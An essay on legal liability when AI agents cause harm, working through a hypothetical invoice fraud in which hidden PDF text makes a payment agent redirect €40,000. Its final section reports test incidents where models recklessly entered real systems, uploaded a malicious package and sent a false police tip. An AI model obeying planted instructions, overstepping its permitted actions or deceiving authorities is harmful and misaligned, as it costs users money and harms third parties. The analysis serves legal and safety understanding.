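Suppose a furniture maker, a limited company with twelve employees, uses an office agent to pay its suppliers. The company that built the agent rents the underlying model from another company. Nannini and colleagues include this kind of agent, which extracts data from invoices, checks it against purchase orders and triggers payment, among the common types.

The firm receives an invoice that appears to come from its timber supplier. Hidden text in the PDF instructs the agent to replace the supplier's bank details and treat the payment as approved. The agent sends €40,000 to a fraudster, and the firm still owes the real supplier for the timber.

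The fraudster is liable for the whole sum, but the firm will probably never find them. The bank will argue that the firm authorised the payment when it gave the agent access to the account. The firm's remaining option is to try to recover the money from the companies behind the agent.

| Route | Against whom | What the firm must prove | Where the claim will probably fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The builder | The builder broke a promise, and this caused the loss | The builder promised little and capped what it would pay |
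| Negligence | The builder or the model developer | A lack of reasonable care caused a loss that the law compensates | The loss is purely financial, and the firm was careless too |
| Product liability | The builder or the model developer | A defect caused a type of damage that the law covers | EU rules exclude companies and this type of loss |
| Agency | The builder | The builder was acting for the firm and went beyond its authority | The builder only supplied software |

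### Contract terms that shift the loss to the user

The firm's most direct claim is against the builder, because the two have a contract. The claim would be strong if the builder had promised that the agent checks new bank details against earlier payments, but software terms usually promise much less. They often provide the product "as is", make the customer responsible for reviewing what it does, and limit compensation to the fees the customer has recently paid. If the firm pays €100 a month and the limit is twelve months' fees, it can recover at most €1,200, or 3% of its loss. Some terms also contain an indemnity, which requires the customer to cover the builder's costs if the customer's use of the agent harms someone else.

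A large customer can negotiate a higher liability limit, but a twelve-person firm usually has to accept the standard terms. Courts in many countries refuse to enforce a limit in some circumstances, such as deliberate wrongdoing. However, businesses generally get less protection from unfair terms than consumers do.

The firm has no contract with the model developer. If the builder has to pay, it can try to recover the money from the developer under the contract between them, which probably limits liability too. The developer would also point out that the builder chose to let the model make payments.

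Contracts between vendors and businesses "do not bind consumers or regulators", according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, quoted in PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026).

Agents also make it less clear who has agreed to what. When an agent clicks "accept" on a website's terms, its user may never have read them. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* finds no settled answer on whether such a user received notice and gave informed consent.

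### Negligence

A negligence claim doesn't require a contract, so the firm could also bring one against the model developer. The firm would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a loss of a kind the law compensates.

The firm can reasonably argue that the builder was careless. Prompt injection is a well-known danger, outsiders write invoices, and calling a supplier to confirm new bank details is an ordinary precaution in accounting. A builder whose agent can pay a new account without such a check has left out a basic safeguard.

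The case against the developer is much weaker. The firm would have to prove that a careful developer would have trained a model more resistant to planted instructions, and that that model would have ignored this invoice. Since even the best models sometimes follow such instructions, the second point may be impossible to prove.

It is also unclear how much care the law expects. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that a claimant would have to show negligence in a company's testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Proving this is hard while the industry is still working out what reasonable safety practice is. It should get easier as standards become firmer, and Frankfurt Kurnit warns that conduct that passes for reasonable care now may then count as negligence.

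Even a careless builder might not have to pay, because the firm has lost only money. In England, Germany and most US states, negligence law generally doesn't compensate purely financial losses, with exceptions such as losses from careless statements that someone reasonably relied on.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a well-known chatbot case, fell within that exception. A passenger had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot wrongly answered that he could book at full price and apply for the reduction afterwards. Air Canada refused to refund the difference. It argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, rejected this argument and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812,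 including interest and fees, and the airline said it would comply.

*Moffatt* is a limited precedent for agents because it doesn't bind other courts and the chatbot in the case only gave information. It would help the furniture maker only if the agent's builder had itself made a careless statement, such as assuring the firm that the agent could safely pay invoices unattended.

The firm's own conduct could also reduce what it recovers, because it let an agent pay large sums without setting a limit or requiring approval. If a court found the builder negligent but held the firm 40% responsible, the firm would recover the remaining 60% of its loss, or €24,000.

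Some scholars think agents require only modest changes to tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) finds that AI largely fits traditional principles. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, Herbosch sees distinctive problems only with systems that are complex or benefit third parties. The invoice case mostly supports him. The rule on financial losses is much older than AI and would cause the same problem if ordinary accounting software had sent the money. Complexity is a newer problem, because the firm may be unable to tell whether the model, the harness or its own settings let the payment through.

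### Why a software agent is not a legal agent

In law, an agent is a person or company that agrees to act for someone else, the principal. What the agent does within its authority binds the principal. Software can't agree to anything, own money or pay damages, so calling a product an agent gives it no legal duties. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to focus on whether the person or company that deployed the software authorised what it did.

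The furniture maker gave the software the job of paying suppliers, so a court may well treat the payment as the firm's own. If the agent had instead ordered €40,000 of timber by mistake from an honest merchant, the firm would probably have to pay for it. The merchant could argue that by setting up the agent to place orders, the firm gave it apparent authority, meaning outsiders could reasonably assume it had permission.

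The firm might do better to argue that the builder itself was its agent, because a company can be a legal agent. The builder would then have had a duty to follow the firm's instructions and act with care. This argument is plausible if the builder runs a payment service for its customers, but much less so if it only sells software that they configure themselves.

Job applicants sued Workday, which makes human resources software, claiming that its screening tool discriminated against them. PYMNTS reports that a court let the claims proceed on the theory that the tool functioned as an agent of the employers using it, which could make Workday directly liable alongside them. The ruling came at an early stage and did not decide whether Workday had discriminated against anyone. If the theory holds, a builder whose product makes decisions for its customers could face claims as well as the customers.

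### EU product liability from December 2026

Under product liability law, people harmed by a defective product can get compensation without proving that anyone was careless. EU member states must apply the new product liability rules in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) from 9 December 2026. As corrected in May 2026, the directive covers products that first reach the EU market, or first go into service there, after 8 December 2026.

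The Directive explicitly counts software as a product. Under its recitals, in the Council of the EU's version, no-fault liability should apply to software, whether standalone or part of another product. According to DataGuidance's summary, another recital treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists software as a service among the products covered, so a builder can't avoid the rules by running its agent in the cloud.

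#### Who has to pay

The builder of an agent is its manufacturer. The model developer can also be liable, as the maker of a component, if a defect in the model made the agent defective. An injured person can then claim the full amount from either company, and the two companies divide the cost between themselves. Victims therefore largely avoid the problem of many hands, since they don't have to work out each company's share.

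A component maker escapes liability if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product. A model developer would often use this defence. If an agent deleted a customer's files, for example, the developer could blame the agent's builder for letting the model run commands without a sandbox.

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside its manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, becomes a manufacturer too. If the original manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim from its EU importer or authorised representative, if there is one.

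Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity. Volunteers who publish a harness would therefore normally not be liable for its defects, but a company that builds the same harness into a commercial product is.

#### What counts as a defect, and how to prove it

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable uses, cybersecurity requirements, and any ability the product has to keep learning after release. A manufacturer remains responsible for the updates it controls, including security updates it should have supplied but didn't.

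Under one provision, a manufacturer's liability isn't reduced when a third party also contributed to the damage. This matters especially for prompt injection, because the builder of a defective agent can't reduce the compensation it owes by blaming the attacker. However, the victim's own fault can reduce the compensation, so a user who approved an obviously dangerous command might receive less.

Manufacturers can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under their control. This defence might protect a developer against an entirely new kind of failure, but it would hardly work for prompt injection, which researchers have studied for years.

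The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. For an agent, most of the evidence is in logs that the builder or the developer holds. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage.

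When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, courts must also presume a defect, or its link to the damage, if the claimant shows that it is likely. The defendant can rebut each of these presumptions, but they should matter a great deal for agents, because customers cannot inspect a rented model, and the model may not make the same mistake again.

#### Who gets nothing

The furniture maker cannot claim under the Directive because it is a company, and only natural persons can claim. A self-employed carpenter who lost the same €40,000 would probably fail too, because the Directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data, but not money sent to a fraudster.

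The Directive also excludes property used only for work and data used for work. This rules out much of the damage that agents have caused so far, including the damage to the PocketOS database. *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026) gives a more everyday example, in which a sales team has an agent merge duplicate customer records and it merges two that belong to different people. The Directive doesn't cover the lost customer history because it is business data.

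The Directive works much better for someone whose personal agent deletes ten years of family photographs while tidying up a home computer. The owner is a natural person, the data are private, and deleting them is arguably an obvious malfunction. The owner has three years to start a claim from when they learned, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and who is liable. The builder's terms cannot limit or exclude this right.

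#### National laws

A directive takes effect through national legislation. Germany's new product liability law replaces the old act from 9 December 2026 and explicitly covers software and AI, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Hesse, 2026). Manufacturers can be liable under the new law for damage from faulty software or missing security updates. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't sue a private company under the Directive and has to rely on existing national law until the new rules are in place.

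Member states may not offer more or less protection than the Directive on the matters it covers, unless it allows them to. Details will still differ because national law decides some questions, such as how far a victim can claim for distress and other non-material harm.

The start date will cause disputes about agents already on sale. The old rules still apply to products that reached the market before 9 December. But an agent launched in 2025 may since have received a new model and several new tools, and a court will have to decide whether it is still the same product.

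National law still mostly governs claims that depend on proving fault. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

### The US: lawsuits before rules

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is for AI's creators to be "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). This policy depends on existing law giving victims someone to sue, and several legal experts in Stanciuc's report doubt that it always does.

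#### California's AB 316

Since 1 January 2026, California law AB 316 has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law covers model developers, agent builders and the businesses that use agents.

AB 316 doesn't create a new right to compensation. A claimant still has to prove negligence or another legal wrong, and defendants keep their other defences, such as arguing that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it. If the furniture maker were in California, the builder couldn't claim that the agent had made the payment on its own initiative. It wouldn't need that defence, though, because it could blame the fraudster or the firm's settings, or rely on the terms of the contract.

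The law is also written for a fairly simple chain of companies. Srinivasan (2026) says it codifies a model in which a developer builds a system, a deployer integrates it and a user directs it. She recommends that lawmakers act before accidents force courts to improvise, by requiring systems that make agents' actions traceable. For example, if the supplier's agent had sent the faulty invoice and the firm's agent had paid it, investigators would need records from both companies.

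#### Proposals in Congress

Two federal proposals from 2026 would create new claims against model developers. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. This standard is close to ordinary negligence, except that the bill itself would establish that developers owe a duty. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would go further and hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

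Under Trahan's approach, a victim wouldn't have to show what a careful developer would have done, which is the hardest part of the furniture maker's claim against the model developer. The furniture maker would benefit only if the final law covered financial losses. Calo thinks courts are unlikely to introduce strict liability on their own, at least if they see AI as socially useful, so it would probably require legislation.

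#### Does the threat of lawsuits make agents safer?

Supporters of the White House's approach can argue that existing law can be applied sooner than new legislation. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has brought several lawsuits against AI companies, told Axios that consumer protection and product liability law can do much of the work of regulating AI while Washington is deadlocked. Florida's attorney general has already sued OpenAI for product liability, according to PYMNTS. Calo expects even ordinary negligence law to push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

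Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission, sees less need for new legal ideas. Hennis reports that Ferguson described agents as tools at a conference in September and rejected the idea that they "break loose" with wills of their own. Ferguson said that when companies had described systems acting beyond human control, later reviews found that the systems had been carrying out someone's instructions.

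This view makes sense when the instruction comes from the user, but it is less helpful after a prompt injection. The furniture maker instructed its agent to pay genuine invoices, and the fraudster instructed it to pay a false one. If liability follows the harmful instruction, the fraudster is liable, but the firm can't find the fraudster.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns in Stanciuc's report that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human without anyone being liable under current law. The main US hacking law requires intent, which the company running the agent may not have had. It is also unclear whether the company that built the model or the business that used it is to blame. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, considers these legal gaps especially serious for model developers.

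Ramakrishnan argues in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, because their findings could later help someone sue them. Society depends heavily on these companies to discover the risks, so Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to check their work in advance. This is a good argument against relying on liability alone, but it doesn't justify leaving victims without compensation.

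### Amazon v. Perplexity

The most important US court ruling on agents so far came from a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep Comet's assistant, which can shop for its user, out of Amazon's store. In November 2025 Amazon sued over the unlabelled agent under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of the store while the case continued.

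On 4 August an appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, cancelled that order. The opinion by Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. The hacking law applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without permission, which means a person or a company.
2. The assistant is "a tool, not a person", so it can't be the one that accesses Amazon.
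3. Access means entering a computer system. Comet runs on the user's own computer and sends screenshots to Perplexity, whose servers return instructions but never contact Amazon's.
4. The user therefore accesses Amazon, with the assistant's help.

The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could turn ordinary shoppers into accomplices to a crime.

Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) calls this a question of first impression, meaning that no earlier ruling had decided it. The court did not consider whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other ways, including under tort law, and it left open what would happen if a company had more control over its agent. The detail about screenshots may prove important because Meta's Muse uses a browser on a computer in Meta's cloud, so a Meta machine visits the shop directly. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's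 AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the ruling as applying to agents that run on the shopper's own machine.

The Ninth Circuit left its ruling against Amazon in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, explains that Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law. The appeals court had pointed out that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. The case has not reached a final judgment.

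Amazon also began blocking Muse in September. Muse users saw a message that access by an unauthorised agent violates conditions "to which our customers have agreed". This wording suggests that the Ninth Circuit's reasoning carries a risk for users. If the user is the one who accesses the site, the user may also be the one who breaks its rules, even if the agent's builder decided to ignore them. Amazon has sued Perplexity, which has far more money than a typical shopper.

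The builder of the furniture maker's agent might cite the ruling to argue that the firm, as the user, made the €40,000 payment. A court could agree and still find that the builder sold the firm a carelessly designed tool, because the Ninth Circuit expressly left tort claims open.

### Insurance

The furniture maker's legal claims are weak, so its insurance may matter more. Most policies don't mention AI. Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* calls this "silent AI", a risk that a policy neither includes nor excludes and that the insurer hasn't priced. It cites a report that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI risks is in such policies. In a 2026 survey by the insurance broker Gallagher, one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already had losses linked to AI.

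An insurance policy that doesn't mention agents can lead to disputes about what it covers. The furniture maker might have crime insurance that pays when a fraudster tricks an employee into sending money, but here the fraudster tricked software and no employee was involved. A cyber policy might cover break-ins, but the invoice came by ordinary email and nobody broke into the firm's computers. The firm should ask its insurer in writing whether a payment by an agent is covered, preferably before it connects the agent to its bank account.

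Builders also need insurance, because someone who wins a claim against a start-up with no money will recover little, and one flaw can affect many customers at once. If the same hidden text worked on agents at 2,000 firms and each firm lost €40,000, the total would be €80 million. Insurers usually count on losses being fairly independent, as house fires mostly are. Most agents run on a few model families, so a new attack on one family could lead to claims from the customers of many unrelated builders in the same week. This gives insurers a reason to raise prices, exclude agents, or insist on precautions such as payment limits.

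### When the developer runs the agent itself

When OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into outside companies' systems during tests in 2026, each company was running a model it had developed itself, so there was no dispute over which company in a supply chain was responsible. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, still finds no clear answer in the law.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models were taking part in cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks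 recklessly.

The companies whose systems the models entered had no contract with Anthropic for the test, so they probably have no claim under contract law. They can't use EU product liability law either, because it doesn't compensate companies. A claim under the US hacking law would be easier than Amazon's in one way, since Anthropic was itself the agent's user. But the companies would still have to show that Anthropic intended to enter a real system, and Anthropic apparently believed the exercise was isolated.

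Their strongest claim is negligence. Anthropic chose the task, built the test environment and made the error that connected it to the internet. The danger of letting a model practise hacking with a live connection is easy to foresee. AB 316 would also matter more here than in the invoice case, because a developer whose model ignored signs that a target was real might well want to blame the model's autonomy, and a Californian court would not allow that defence.

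The victims would still need a loss that negligence law compensates. Deleted or damaged data might qualify. If a company's only loss was the money it paid staff to investigate and change passwords, the defendant could argue that the loss was purely financial, the same obstacle the furniture maker faces.

Anthropic's report would be useful evidence in such a claim, since it describes both the error and the models' behaviour. Ramakrishnan worries that a company becomes easier to sue when it investigates itself and publishes the results. That could discourage disclosure, which the White House has tried to encourage. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a false tip to the police during testing, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies in October to report incidents and repair any harm. Stanciuc quotes its warning that "delayed notification" and a failure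 to take responsibility "will not be tolerated".
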